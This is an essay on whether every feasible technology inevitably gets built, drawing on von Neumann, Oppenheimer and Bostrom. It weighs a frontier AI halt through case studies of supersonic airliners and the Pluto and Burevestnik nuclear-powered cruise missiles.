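# Technologies left unbuilt on purpose, and whether a halt to frontier AI could hold

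## The claim that everything feasible gets built once, and how to test it

Technological inevitability is the view that once people can build something, someone will, whatever anyone else would prefer. Scientists and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1940s, at first mostly over nuclear weapons and computing. The strictest form of this view is that every feasible technology gets a prototype, meaning a first working instance. A technology is feasible when at least one state, company, laboratory or person has the knowledge and resources to build it.

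People who think that nobody can stop AI often argue that every feasible technology gets built at least once. Some of their opponents want a halt to frontier AI, meaning they want to stop making general-purpose AI models more capable than the best existing ones. If the claim is true, a halt can only delay the more capable model and perhaps change who makes it. A single technology that capable actors knowingly left unbuilt would refute the claim, and the practical question would then be under what conditions they held back. Such a case would show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for AI.

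### Where the claim comes from

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), published in *Fortune*, made the most careful early case that restraint fails. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He expected nuclear energy, automation and climate control to let any one country's actions affect the whole earth, and he asked whether banning the worst techniques could help.

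He thought not, for three reasons. First, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science had managed it for perhaps half a decade at a time. Second, a country that cheats on a ban gains a military edge, so somebody would have to enforce the ban worldwide. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if countries had already settled the conflicts that make the techniques dangerous. Third, and in his view most important, prohibition went against the whole ethos of the industrial age, and only a catastrophe on the scale people feared could change that.

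Von Neumann ranked the ethos of the age highest among his three reasons, but it is the weakest. Anyone can check the other two case by case, since some dangerous devices have few closely related useful technologies and some kinds of cheating are easy to detect. His main evidence for the ethos was how quickly the worst-hit countries rebuilt their industry after the Second World War, which does little to show that nobody will ever decline to build a particular machine.

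He wrote of climate control and similar powers that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited". This is a forecast about use, and it has so far failed for his own example. He expected large-scale intervention in the climate within a few decades, but seventy years later no state is known to have tried to change the global climate on purpose. It is less clear whether this is restraint, because he also named the main technical obstacle, which was that nobody could predict the results in detail.

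Dennis Gabor, the Hungarian-British physicist who invented holography, usually gets the credit for the claim that what can be made will be made. He meant it as a complaint, though people quote it as a law. In a passage from his book *Innovations* (1970), reproduced in Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*, he wrote that the most urgent problem for today's technology was to repair the damage done by yesterday's. The New York Review of Books places him in a literature of scientific self-criticism and quotes his phrases "compulsive innovation" and "growth addiction". People sometimes break addictions, so the comparison implies a strong tendency, which is a good deal weaker than a law.

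J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, came closer than either of them to the one-prototype claim. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) reprints Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony to a board reviewing his security clearance. Asked whether his doubts about developing the hydrogen bomb had grown as it became more practicable, he said the opposite had happened. Once he saw how to do it, "one had to at least make the thing" and work out afterwards what to do with it. The 1949 programme had made so little technical sense that one could still argue against wanting the bomb at all, but he found the 1951 programme "technically so sweet" that one no longer could. This is one man's account of a temptation, but it suggests that a promise to abstain from a technology that is still out of reach may weaken once somebody sees how to build it.

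Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had a different reason for giving up on restraint. He argued in 1947 that scientists could not even choose to suppress their new techniques, because abstaining would only leave the field to the most irresponsible engineers. Winner counters such fatalism by quoting the art historian George Kubler, who remarked that where a person "can contemplate an action without committing it", the conditions for an event do not guarantee that it will happen.

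Wiener's argument can also be self-fulfilling. A laboratory that expects its rivals to build a technology anyway loses most of its reason to hold back, and if all the laboratories reason this way, they all build it. Similarly, Chandler (1995), in a survey of technological determinism, reports that its critics fear a belief in unstoppable technology deters people from intervening. In a line quoted at the top of Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen write that technology may not drive history, but the belief of influential people that it does "has real consequences".

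Chandler also separates three statements that people confuse under the name "technological imperative": that because we can do something, we ought to do it; that we must do it, as an operational requirement; and that we inevitably will do it, in time. Oppenheimer was expressing something like the first, a duty. The claim that everything feasible gets built once is a forecast, so history can refute it.

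### Bostrom's conjecture and the stronger claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea most exactly in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he called it the technological completion conjecture. He conjectured that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if no one can build it today. He argues that neglecting a capability only delays it, because researchers may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

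Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even as research continued in related areas. Deliberate restraint would look like the second case. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it.

The claim that everything feasible gets a prototype is much stronger than Bostrom's conjecture about "important basic capabilities", but it is easy to slide from one to the other. According to its edit history, the entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, once limited the conjecture to those capabilities. A later version covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow.

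Even this wider version is about capabilities. A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean within a day, and humanity has it as soon as any machine makes it possible. The prototype claim covers every machine that could have made it possible. Bostrom's conjecture could therefore be true even if a hundred designs were never built, provided something else did their job.

The conjecture also gives no date by which a technology will be built. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 1% chance that somebody builds a certain forbidden device. The chance that it is still unbuilt after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 61% after fifty years and 5% after three hundred. So a person who believes that every feasible technology eventually gets built and a person who thinks a fifty-year halt could hold may both be right.

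The yearly chance doesn't have to stay the same, either. If it halved every decade, because the wish for the device faded or the habit of abstaining grew stronger, the device would have about an 82% chance of never being built. Bostrom's mechanism would instead raise the yearly chance, as better tools made the device cheaper to build. People anticipated this in 1974 and 1975, when an international group of molecular biologists declared a temporary moratorium on part of their own DNA research. Winner reports that speakers at meetings on the subject often raised the prospect that high-school chemistry students would soon be able to do the dangerous work. The moratorium was short-lived because the scientists decided that existing safeguards were adequate. Much of the dispute over inevitability is about whether the wish to build something fades faster than the difficulty of building it.

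The difference between capabilities and prototypes does not help advocates of an AI halt. Machine intelligence beyond the human level is about as clear an example of an important basic capability as one could name, and there may be many routes to it. Unbuilt bombs and aircraft can refute the claim about prototypes without weakening Bostrom's conjecture about AI. However, the conjecture gives no reason to think that a halt must fail within a given number of years.

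### What "built" means

Much of the confusion about unbuilt technologies comes from the word "built". It helps to distinguish five stages of development. In a proposal, somebody says what a technology would do and why it would be worth having. A design sets out how it would work, in drawings, calculations and dimensions. In a component test, engineers make and run a critical part on its own, such as an engine on a test stand. A prototype is the first complete version that works, however badly. Deployment is regular use, whether by an air force or by paying passengers.

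Technologies can stop at any rung, including the fourth. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam engine in antiquity, but it never became more than what Winner calls "an interesting toy".

Many supposed counterexamples concern only deployment. Chandler argues against the technological imperative by pointing out that people do not always develop what is technically possible, citing the lack of commitment to alternative energy sources. But solar cells and wind turbines already existed in 1995, so his example does not refute the claim that everything feasible gets built once, and they have since been installed in enormous numbers. He also quotes the writer Michael Shallis's claim that the Chinese discovered gunpowder but chose not to develop the gun, although bronze guns survive from thirteenth-century China. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) gives a much better list in Verfassungsblog's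 *Paths Untaken*, though it also mixes stages of development, ranging from bombs that were designed but never built to electric cars that lost their market.

The stage at which people stop developing a technology also determines what they leave behind. If they stop at the design stage, they leave documents. If they stop after a successful component test, they leave engineers who know that the hardest part works. Once they have built a prototype, anyone who hears of it knows that the whole technology is possible, and no later decision can undo that knowledge.

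The result also depends on how finely one describes a technology. Presumably nobody has built a bicycle with nineteen wheels, and if that counts as a technology, the prototype claim is false, but only trivially. With coarse enough descriptions, almost everything already exists. If "the nuclear weapon" is a single technology, for example, then every nuclear weapon that designers thought of but never built counts as built.

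### Four tests for a counterexample

A technology is deliberately unbuilt, in a sense that would really count against the claim, if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It was feasible at the time.
2. Some capable actor had a reason to build it.
3. There is no known working instance.
4. A decision explains the absence better than cost, technical failure or lack of use.

Feasibility is hard to establish for a technology that was never built, because the only conclusive proof that somebody could have built it would be that somebody did. The remaining evidence is components that worked, similar technologies that exist, and calculation. Bostrom recommends a kind of calculation that the engineer Eric Drexler called "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and established physical laws to work out how a system would behave that nobody can build yet. Bostrom concedes that it will not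 always give a definite yes or no. It also addresses what is possible in principle, whereas feasibility in the first test depends on who had the money, materials and skilled people in a particular year.

Requiring that someone had a reason to build the technology rules out the bicycle as a counterexample. The best evidence of such a reason is money, such as a funded programme or a customer's order. An enthusiastic inventor's memorandum is weaker evidence, because inventors propose far more than anyone would pay for.

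The fourth test is the hardest to apply because motives are often mixed. A minister who cancels a project may cite its price, its dangers and the merits of a rival project all at once. One way to apply the test is to ask whether the actor would have gone ahead without the objection, given the same budget and knowledge. Cost is especially hard to judge, since every decision not to build a technology is in a sense a judgement that it isn't worth the money. But a technology that nobody wanted very much is a poor guide to AI, which rich and powerful actors want badly. Maas acknowledges that in only a few of his own cases does restraint seem to have come from real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. In others, the people in charge thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, or they were busy fighting one another.

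### Why the evidence misleads

The third test depends on the word "known". A photograph or a defector can establish that a prototype exists, but no similar evidence can establish that none does. Every counterexample is therefore provisional, and a list of them will probably include a few technologies that somebody built in secret. If von Neumann was right that secrecy in military science lasts perhaps half a decade, fifty years without a known prototype would be fairly strong evidence that nobody built one. But he was speaking of whole fields of knowledge that many people used in their work, and a single device or a vial in a freezer is easier to hide.

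The argument so far suggests that people overestimate restraint, but Maas argues, with equally good reasons, that they underestimate it. People remember dangerous new weapons and collapsed arms-control treaties, while a weapon that was proposed but never built is likely to end up in an "obscure footnote". His survey covers only publicly documented cases. Others may have left no clear records, or may involve technologies so absent today that nobody thinks to ask whether they could have been built. Even when a case is documented, later readers tend to misjudge the motive. They assume that the technology was never viable, that the government knew this, and that it would have raced ahead had it seen a chance. Under these assumptions, no case can count as restraint, because every unbuilt technology is taken to have been impossible.

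Maas is right about the bias, but not every forgotten proposal should be counted. Many must have been sales pitches or relied on physics that would not have worked, so they fail the first test. Nobody knows how many feasible technologies there have been, how many exist in secret, or how many were dropped and forgotten. Without those numbers, we cannot say whether capable actors abstain in one case out of ten or one out of a thousand. Well-documented cases can still show how restraint came about and whether it lasted.

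### When the first one is the one that matters

How much a single prototype matters depends on the technology. Some technologies do almost all their harm through wide use, but with others the first instance might be enough for disaster. In a shorter companion to his longer essay, with the same title and year, Bostrom warned of engineered viruses that would combine "the easy contagion and mutability of influenza with the lethality of HIV". Such a virus copies itself, so if it escaped from the laboratory it could spread without anyone deciding to deploy it, and the top two rungs of the ladder would become one. An AI model is somewhere in between. It does not spread as a virus does, but anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it, and it is not obvious which version should count as the prototype.

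Stopping a first prototype is a different problem from stopping wide use. Before a prototype exists, the technology has no customers, factories or workers who depend on it, so fewer people will fight a ban. But there is also no demonstrated harm, so people who want the ban have to argue from calculations. Once the technology is in use, the harm may be obvious, but more people have an interest in defending it.

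The standard of success differs even more. Restraint over self-spreading organisms fails if even one laboratory makes one. Suppose that twenty laboratories could, and that each has a 99% chance of abstaining, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty abstain is only 82%. One manufacturer out of twenty building a supersonic airliner would hardly matter, because it would still need airlines to buy the aircraft, airports to take it and countries to let it fly overhead.

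## Supersonic airliners: built, flown and then given up

People who deny that technology is unstoppable often cite the supersonic airliner, because passengers could cross the Atlantic faster in 1990 than they can now. It shows that a technology can go out of use, but not that a feasible technology can go without a prototype. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, and the British and French Concorde followed on 2 March 1969. Boeing never completed their American rival, the 2707, because Congress stopped funding it in 1971, while the company was working on the first two prototypes.

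### The two that flew

Soviet factories built sixteen Tu-144s. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing fourteen people. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata in November 1977 and stopped the following June, after 55 passenger flights. Few people remember the plane, and National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) calls Concorde the only passenger jet to have flown faster than sound.

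Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Britain and France built twenty, and fourteen entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. Each carried about a hundred people at twice the speed of sound and flew from London to New York in around three and a half hours. It burned roughly as much fuel on the crossing as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many passengers.

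Airlines once held options on about seventy Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned, ever bought any. British Airways made an operating profit on its fleet from the 1980s by charging very high fares. However, it did not have to recover the development cost of more than £1 billion, which taxpayers had covered. Its profit is therefore weak evidence that a private company could have made money by developing such an aircraft.

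In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, just after the September 11 attacks had cut demand for transatlantic travel. With few passengers and rising maintenance bills, Air France and British Airways retired the aircraft in 2003.

### The one that Congress cancelled

President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan American took options on Concorde. The government was to pay three quarters of the development cost, and Kennedy promised that its share would not exceed $750 million. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a titanium aircraft designed to carry 250 to 300 people at nearly Mach 3. Its swinging wings turned out to be too heavy, so Boeing switched to a fixed wing in 1968. By late 1969, 26 airlines had reserved delivery slots for 122 aircraft.

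The project got as far as testing components. General Electric had been running the engine on the ground since 1967. Boeing had a full-size mock-up and had started on two prototypes, but neither was close to flying.

The Senate first voted against the project in December 1970, but a compromise kept it going for a few more months. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and six days later the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The House reversed its decision in May, by 201 to 197, but the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving the project. By then the government had spent more than $800 million, and closing down the contracts brought the total to about $1 billion.

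Much of the argument was about money. Supporters pointed to jobs, exports and the sums already spent, and said royalties would repay the government once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. Opponents asked why private investors would not fund the aircraft if sales were likely. Economists with views as different as those of Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy. So did the physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a White House review that recommended cancellation. He told Congress that the aircraft would make as much noise on take-off as fifty jumbo jets.

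Supporters responded to complaints about sonic booms by promising that the aircraft would fly supersonically only over the sea. This promise made the aircraft more tolerable to people on the ground, but left airlines with fewer routes on which its speed would be useful.

The ozone argument, often cited as a reason for the cancellation, came late. In March 1971, the month of the decisive votes, the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House subcommittee that water vapour from a large fleet would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer. Supporters of the aircraft ridiculed him for his interest in UFOs. That August, after Congress had decided, the chemist Harold Johnston published a more serious warning, about nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Both warnings assumed hundreds of aircraft, and the world never had more than a few dozen.

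Six members of the House or three senators could have reversed the March vote in their chamber by changing sides. With margins that narrow, cost or noise alone might not have been enough to stop the aircraft. Supporters warned that the United States would lose a huge market to Concorde and the Tu-144, which were both already flying, but Congress cancelled the aircraft anyway. That market turned out to be small. Only fourteen Concordes went into airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers to Alma-Ata for only a few months.

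### Sonic booms and the 1973 ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes, so they pile up into shock waves. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation, describes in its proposed rule *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) how shock waves form all along the aircraft and merge as they travel, until only two are left, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear these two as a crack or a clap of thunder.

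The boom trails the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it passes Mach 1, and everyone along the route hears it in turn. From Concorde's cruising height, the boom reached a strip about fifty miles wide. A flight from New York to Los Angeles at that height would have sent a boom across some 120,000 square miles. The jump in pressure was about two pounds per square foot, only a thousandth of normal air pressure, but it was loud because it came so suddenly.

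In 1964 the US government tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. Air Force jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, on a published schedule. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms, and thousands had complained of cracked plaster and broken windows. Aerospace America traces the later ban on civil supersonic flights to such complaints about military aircraft.

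In 1973, two years after Congress cancelled the Boeing 2707, the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation. The agency said its aim was to protect people from sonic booms. It limited speed rather than the boom itself because researchers could not yet say what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms. The FAA also said that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might one day be possible, and it allowed special authorisations partly so that future aircraft could demonstrate this. The ban was therefore close to a moratorium, although it lasted more than fifty years.

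### Was it the ban or the economics?

The ban made supersonic airliners harder to sell. Braniff, an American airline, flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, but it had to keep them just below the speed of sound and could not fill the seats. With fewer routes available, manufacturers also sell fewer aircraft and have to charge more for each. For example, a manufacturer that spends $10 billion on development has to recover $20 million per aircraft if it sells 500, but $100 million if it sells 100. A ban can therefore cause the poor economics that people later blame for the failure.

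Supersonic airliners would probably have struggled even without the FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Pan American and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued the ban, though they knew it was probably coming. Oil prices then roughly quadrupled within a year, which was particularly bad for an aircraft that burned so much fuel. The ban also left ocean routes open. Concorde flew across the Atlantic for 27 years, on one of the richest routes in the world, and no manufacturer built a successor to compete with it.

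The Soviet Union is the closest example of what would have happened without a ban. Its government let the Tu-144 fly supersonically over land and did not need to make a profit. Aeroflot still gave up after seven months because the aircraft was unreliable and burned too much fuel. A better aircraft might have done well on the same route, so the failure is mainly evidence against that generation of aircraft.

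Two later American projects failed as well. Between 1990 and 1999 NASA worked with manufacturers on an airliner that would carry 300 people across the oceans at Mach 2.4, at fares only slightly above ordinary ones. The work ended without anyone deciding to build it. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98 and so would have been legal everywhere. Airlines preferred lower running costs to higher speed, and in December 2002 Boeing dropped it for the slower, more economical aircraft that became the 787. The Sonic Cruiser would have been only about 15% faster, and airlines were short of money after the September 11 attacks, but their choice suggests they did not value speed very highly.

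On balance, economics explains most of the long absence of large supersonic airliners, and the ban made their economics worse. The ban may have mattered more for small supersonic jets, whose owners would want to fly between cities in the same country. Nobody built one while the ban was in force, so it is hard to tell.

### The return since 2025

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, flew a small piloted demonstrator called XB-1 faster than sound on 28 January 2025 and again two weeks later. The company reported that no audible boom reached the ground. On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to replace the overland ban with a noise standard.

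The FAA's proposal, published in July 2026, would let civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure jump at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one eighteenth of Concorde's. The old ban was still in force in November 2026, and the executive order requires a final standard by 6 June 2027. Congress was also considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act when the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) reviewed the proposal in August.

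Aircraft can meet such a strict limit by flying only a little faster than sound. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the ground. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. The speed of sound varies with the square root of the absolute temperature, which is typically about 288 kelvin at the ground and 217 at cruising height. The greatest quiet speed in still air is therefore the square root of 288/217, or about Mach 1.15. An ordinary airliner cruises at about Mach 0.85, so a five-hour cruise would shrink to a little under four hours. Concorde saved much more time, so the new rule would restore only part of what the ban took away.

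With the X-59, NASA is trying to make faster flight quiet too. *X-59 Officially Changes Hands From Lockheed to NASA* (Daleo, 2026) explains that the aircraft's nose takes up nearly a third of its length and its engine sits on top, both meant to keep the shock waves from merging so that people hear a thump of about 75 decibels. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and went supersonic in June 2026. *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it had made 41 flights by late October and reached Mach 1.53, but that NASA had not begun the acoustic tests. After those tests, NASA plans to fly it over several towns and ask residents what they thought of the noise. Even if the results are good, the aircraft might not meet the proposed rule, which limits pressure rather than loudness. A pressure change that builds up gently can be quiet and still exceed the limit.

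Boom has not yet built its airliner, Overture, which it designed to cruise at Mach 1.7. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, saying that supersonic passenger flight was not a priority, and Boom decided to develop its own engine. It first ran a prototype of the engine's core in November 2026 (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). Boom also plans to use the core in gas turbines that generate electricity for data centres, which would give it income that does not depend on airlines. The company had aimed for 2029, but in October the head of United Airlines, Scott Kirby, said "it's going to take longer", without saying which milestone he meant (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). United has agreed to buy Overtures if they meet its requirements. Overture's success or failure would be the best evidence about the economics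 since Concorde, especially if the FAA lifts the ban first.

### Does the Boeing 2707 count?

Supersonic airliners in general were not deliberately left unbuilt, because two models carried passengers. The Boeing 2707 is a better candidate. It meets at least two of the four conditions for a counterexample, because nobody built one and there was clearly demand for it. The government had paid for years of work on it, and airlines had joined a waiting list to buy it.

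The Boeing 2707 was probably feasible, at least as a prototype. Its engine had run, and the XB-70, an experimental American bomber about as heavy as a large airliner, had reached Mach 3 in 1965. It is much less certain that Boeing could have made the 2707 quiet and light enough to sell.

The reason for its absence is harder to settle. Congress had paid for the project for eight years, and the last votes were so close that it might well have continued if nobody had objected to the noise. But many who voted against the aircraft thought it was a bad investment, and Concorde's sales suggest they were right. Congress did choose to stop, but cost explains that choice at least as well as restraint does.

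Even if restraint had been the only reason for cancelling the 2707, the case would be a weak counterexample. The plane would have been bigger and faster than Concorde but would have done the same job, and people already knew that an airliner could fly faster than sound.

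## The nuclear-powered cruise missile: cancelled in 1964, revived by Russia

In July 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a joint effort by the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission to build an uncrewed, nuclear-powered missile that would fly at three times the speed of sound, a few hundred feet above the ground. No other country had such a weapon, whereas two rivals to the Boeing 2707 were already flying when Congress gave up that airliner. Pluto's reactor worked, and the government cancelled the project within weeks of its best test. More than fifty years later Russia announced its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, which apparently flew for many hours over the Arctic in October 2025.

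### How a reactor can drive a missile

A ramjet is a jet engine without a compressor. Its forward speed forces air into the front and compresses it. The engine then heats the air, which expands and rushes out of the back, pushing the missile forward. An ordinary ramjet heats the air by burning fuel, whereas Pluto's would have passed it through a hot reactor core. Since a ramjet produces no thrust at rest, booster rockets would have got the missile up to speed first.

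A reactor uses uranium so slowly that wear, rather than fuel, would have limited the missile's range. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), engineers expected the missile to fly for at least 24 hours before heat and radiation began to damage it. At about 2,300 miles an hour, it would have covered some 55,000 miles in that time, more than twice the distance around the world. It could have circled until ordered to attack, then approached its target from any direction.

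The same simplicity made the engine dirty. A power station keeps its reactor behind thick concrete, but Pluto had to be light. It would have carried a few thousand pounds of shielding to protect its own electronics and warheads, whereas a crewed nuclear aircraft needed more than 100,000 pounds. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) describes three ways such engines spread radioactivity. Neutrons escaping from the core make the surrounding air radioactive. They also make the engine's metal parts radioactive, and the hot airstream then wears the metal away. Fragments of split atoms leak from the fuel into the exhaust.

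Accounts differ on how much harm this would have done. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an assurance that the leaking fragments would be harmless because the missile's speed would scatter them over a huge area. But the Nevada National Security Site (2023), the project's test ground, says Pluto would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path". The missile never flew, so there are no measurements to settle the question. The assurance also covered only normal flight, while every flight was to end with the reactor hitting a target or sinking in the sea.

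### The Tory tests

The engineers called their reactors Tory. The core had to run at about 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, a temperature at which even special alloys lose their strength, so they made it of ceramic, with parts from the Coors Porcelain Company in Colorado. On 14 May 1961 the first version, Tory II-A, ran for a few seconds on a railway car in the Nevada desert. Chapman University's *Tory II A Nuclear Ramjet Engine* (2021) puts its power at 160 megawatts. In May 1964 a later version, Tory II-C, ran for five minutes at 513 megawatts, enough to produce more than 35,000 pounds of thrust.

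To imitate flight at Mach 3, the engineers had to blow about a ton of hot air through the reactor every second. They stored a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well casing, enough for about eight minutes at that rate. The test stand's limited air supply was therefore at least part of the reason the run lasted only five minutes. Still, five minutes on a railway car did not show that the reactor's brittle ceramic could survive a day of flight in rough air near the ground.

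Pluto stopped after a successful component test, one stage short of a prototype. Theodore Merkle, who led the work at the Livermore laboratory in California, had said in 1958 that existing knowledge was enough to build a nuclear ramjet and that it was "just a question of do you want it or not".

### Why the United States did not want it

By 1964 the United States could reach the same targets as Pluto with ballistic missiles in silos and submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, generally regarded new strategic weapons as unnecessary, and the Pentagon thought the existing missiles would be safe from attack far into the future. Flight tests of Pluto would have cost another $200 million to $500 million.

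Congress had backed the project for years, and it objected mostly to paying for research that led nowhere. In April 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy cut the budget to make the Pentagon choose between flying the missile and abandoning it. After the May test succeeded, the House Appropriations Committee argued that further tests were pointless, because the reactor had been shown to work and the military had no requirement for it. The committee left $1 million to mothball the project. On 1 July the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force cancelled it, after spending $260 million.

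Fear of the weapon played some part. According to the Nevada National Security Site, some in the military worried that the missile would endanger American allies, and Chapman University's *Project Pluto Memorabilia* (2021) reports that the Defense and State departments came to see it as "too provocative". Popular histories often add that there was nowhere safe to fly it and that the Soviet Union might have built a copy, but neither reason appears in the magazine's account from that summer or in the test site's own summary. Both are plausible, since a reactor that strayed off course could have come down on a town, and the United States had no defence against such a missile either.

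Maas's list of technologies left unbuilt, in Verfassungsblog, includes nuclear ramjet missiles among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. The evidence from 1964 suggests that Pluto was cancelled mainly because it was redundant. Hecla and Kemp also conclude that the project ended because Congress saw no clear military purpose for it, not for technical reasons. Pluto was probably feasible and some people badly wanted it, but it is a doubtful case of deliberate restraint, because the lack of a clear military use explains the cancellation at least as well as any objection to the weapon.

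### Russia builds a different one

The Soviet Union had also tried nuclear flight and given it up. In 1961 it flew a bomber with a working reactor on board, though the reactor did not drive the engines. A nuclear-powered version never got beyond the design stage. The United States had made a similar test flight in 1955.

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament about a nuclear-powered cruise missile and played footage of a launch. Russia calls it Burevestnik, after the storm petrel, and NATO calls it Skyfall. According to Russian media reports, the programme began in 2001.

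The Russian missile's engine is most likely a turbojet, in which a spinning compressor pushes air through the reactor, although many observers assumed that Russia had revived Pluto's ramjet. Hecla and Kemp, nuclear engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a scale computer model of the missile from Russian videos, using objects of known size in the factory footage, such as a workbench and a fire extinguisher. They found that the missile is about 9.5 metres long and has the wings of an aircraft that flies slower than sound, a speed at which a ramjet would work very badly. They estimate that it needs around 4.3 megawatts in level flight, less than a hundredth of what Tory II-C produced. The most similar American design is a study from before Pluto for a nuclear version of a slower missile called Snark.

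Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed Burevestnik launches before 2020, although American intelligence counted at least two as partial successes. On 8 August 2019, while a team was recovering a test missile, an explosion at the Nyonoksa range on Russia's northern coast killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Hecla suggested in Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) that the reactor may have restarted as the team hauled it from the seabed.

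The evidence that a reactor was involved is good. Russia's weather service reported detecting short-lived fission products near the site, then deleted the report. Doctors in contact with the injured told reporters about contamination with radioactive caesium, and Russian monitoring stations along the plume's expected path went offline. A rise in radioactive iodine in Norway is also consistent with a reactor but does not prove it alone.

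### What Russia claims and what others confirm

Putin claimed a successful flight in his 2018 speech. In October 2023 he again said that tests had succeeded, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Presidential pronouncements* (2023) reports that he also promised mass production soon. He gave no technical details. Reuters' *Russia tested new nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile* (2025) reports that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Putin the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025.

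Norwegian officials have confirmed that Russia launched the missile from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and that it flew "significantly longer than before", but they did not confirm the distance or the flight time. Gerasimov's figures give an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, close to what Hecla and Kemp's model predicts. That makes the claim credible, though invented figures would presumably be plausible too.

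The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile* is weak evidence about whether a reactor powered the flight. Hecla and Kemp estimate that 15 hours of flight would make at least 300 terabecquerels of radioactive gas from the air alone (a terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays a second). Nearly all of it would be argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours. After a day, about one ten-thousandth would be left, and the wind would have diluted it.

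So outsiders have good evidence that a long flight took place, and reasonable grounds to believe that a reactor powered it. If one did, this was the first nuclear-powered aircraft known to have flown. There is still no independent evidence that it flew the full 14,000 kilometres.

It is much less clear that Russia has a usable weapon. In May 2026, almost three years after promising mass production, Putin said that work on the missile was in its "final stage", according to the state news agency TASS. In August, Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* that ships and radiation-monitoring aircraft had again gathered around Novaya Zemlya. No public report of a launch seems to have followed.

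### A reason that stopped holding

American planners dropped Pluto because ballistic missiles could get through to their targets, while Russia says it is building Burevestnik because missile defences might one day stop them. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia test fires its Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile*, Russia presented the weapon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. The United States had announced in 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences since 1972. More recently, Mulko (2026), in *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*, quoted Igor Korotchenko, the editor of a Russian defence magazine. Korotchenko argued that Russia is testing a low-flying missile because the planned American "Golden Dome" is meant mainly to intercept missiles in space.

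The ability to evade missile defences was also one of the best arguments for Pluto. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out in 1964 that defences against ballistic missiles could not stop a low-flying cruise missile. The argument failed at the time because nobody had such defences, and it grew stronger once the United States began building them. The decision to cancel Pluto depended on a military balance that could change, and it did not bind other countries. Russia had never promised not to build such a missile.

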